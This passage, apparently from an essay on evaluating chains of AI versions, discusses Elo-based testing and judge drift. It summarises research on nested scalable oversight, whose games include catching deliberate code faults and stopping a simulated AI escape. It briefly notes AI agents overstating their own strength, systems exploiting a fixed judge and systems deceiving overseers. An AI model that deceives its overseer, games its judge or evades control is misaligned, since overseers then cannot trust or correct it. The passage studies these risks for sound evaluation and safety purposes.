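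Liu and Wang also had their program play people online, where it settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. That rank is better evidence of the program's strength than any number of matches against itself, but one measurement at the end can't show how steadily it improved.

Outside opponents are especially useful when a system's developer is also an AI system. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines 34 chess programs that AI agents wrote. Fifteen came with the agent's own method of estimating strength, and 11 of those estimates were between 200 and 1,100 Elo points too high. Two of the four fairly accurate estimates came from at least 100 games against each of several levels of Stockfish. These results are a good reason not to let a system design the only test of its own progress, though they aren't evidence about chains of versions, because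 few of the programs used matches against themselves.

### Keeping the judge comparable

The rules of chess and Go decide every match in the same way, but the judge of a text may change between the first step and the tenth. A run of 55 percent win rates then doesn't measure the same thing throughout. Keeping one judge solves that problem, but systems that train against a fixed judge can learn its weaknesses, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

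A developer who replaces the judge should have the new judge repeat some old comparisons. Suppose the old judge preferred version 3 to version 2 in 56 percent of pairs, and the new judge prefers each version in half of the same pairs. At least one judge is wrong about that step, and fresh human verdicts could help show which. Even an unchanged judge needs retesting at each step.

### What nested oversight measures

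Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled a related chain. A trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a system that is stronger still. At each level j, the overseer and the system it oversees play a game, and the overseer's chance of winning, pⱼ, follows from their Elo ratings at that game. Oversight works only if the overseer wins at every level, so with n levels the overall chance of success is

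P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each level has a 95 percent chance of success, all ten levels succeed only 60 percent of the time. For all ten to succeed 95 percent of the time, each level needs a success rate of about 99.5 percent.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. When the final system's general ability was 400 Elo points above the first overseer's, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7 percent even with the best number of levels, and a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. The other games involved identifying a player with a secret role, finding deliberate faults in code, and stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation. The estimated success rates for those games were much lower, but guessing also rarely succeeds in them.

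These figures measure whether oversight succeeded, not whether any system became more competent. An overseer could succeed at every level of a chain in which no version writes better than the last, and a system that deceives its overseer may still give better career advice than its predecessor.

Multiplying the chances makes sense when a single failure, such as a hidden fault that every later version inherits, ruins everything after it. It makes less sense for ordinary quality, because a step that makes stories slightly worse can be followed by one that makes them much better. The formula also treats the levels as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors could depend on one another, which could make the overall result better or worse.

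### Large steps or small ones

Christiano argues that small steps help because an overseer can keep up with a system that is only slightly more capable. The model partly supports this. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage at the game over a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point at the game for either side. Suppose also that the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

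| Number of levels | Chance of success at each level | Chance of success at all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps are each easier, but with more than two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit. More steps would help if the gap in general ability were larger. Engels and colleagues find that a single step appears best when the overseer is at a disadvantage even against an equally capable system.

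For a developer measuring improvement, the main argument against small steps is the amount of testing they require. The next table divides a total gain of 70 Elo points into equal steps and uses the same statistical standard as before.

| Number of steps | True win rate at each step | Comparisons per step | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 55% | 780 | 1,560 |
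| 5 | 52% | 4,900 | 24,500 |
| 10 | 51% | 19,600 | 196,000 |

The total number of comparisons rises roughly with the cube of the number of steps, because halving the size of each step quadruples the comparisons needed to test it and doubles the number of steps to test.

Supporters of small steps can reply that these figures are based on judges being equally accurate whatever the size of the step. Judges may find it easier to compare two versions that differ in only one respect. This has some support from Bakshi and colleagues, who found that votes between versions of the same model were unusually lopsided. A developer can also undo a small step more easily. But nobody has shown that, as steps shrink, judgments of writing or advice become accurate enough to make up for the many more tests required.

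The developer can partly reconcile the two sides by training in small steps and testing thoroughly only after several of them. For example, the developer could take ten steps, check each one only for obvious damage, and then run a thorough match between the tenth version and the original. That match needs only about 190 comparisons if the steps have added up to 70 points. A bad step could go undetected for several rounds, so the developer has to keep every version to be able to find it and go back.

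### A long-run experiment

The closest existing experiment for writing and advice is the ten rounds of training in *J-Zero*, but only language models scored the results. A better experiment would follow a system for at least ten steps and keep every version, including failed candidates.

For each candidate, the researchers would record how many earlier attempts they had made at the same step, which prompts and judges they used, and the results of the first test and the confirmation. They would also record the length and formatting of the answers and how often each judge missed known errors. They would compare each promoted version with its predecessor, several older versions and an unrelated system, using fresh prompts each time.

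The researchers would also need a control chain that can't really improve. Each candidate could be the original system retrained on the same data with a different random starting point, and the rules for promotion would stay exactly the same. Any rating increase in this chain would measure the inflation from luck and selection. A second control chain could change only the length and layout of the answers at each step, which would show how much the judge rewards surface appeal.

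Experts would compare the tenth version's answers with the original's without knowing which was which. Suppose each step had recorded a 55 percent win rate, which would imply that the tenth version beats the original 88 percent of the time. If the usual judge also preferred the tenth version about 88 percent of the time but the experts were evenly divided, a bias shared by all the steps would probably explain the recorded gains. If the usual judge was evenly divided too, the more likely explanation would be luck or preferences that run in a circle. About 100 independent comparisons would be enough to tell an 88 percent preference from an even split, since the margin of error is at most 10 percentage points.

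To test advice, the researchers could also randomly assign people to the original or the tenth version and track what happens to them. If ten gains of 0.05 standard deviations add up to 0.5, about 63 people per arm would be enough to detect the total.
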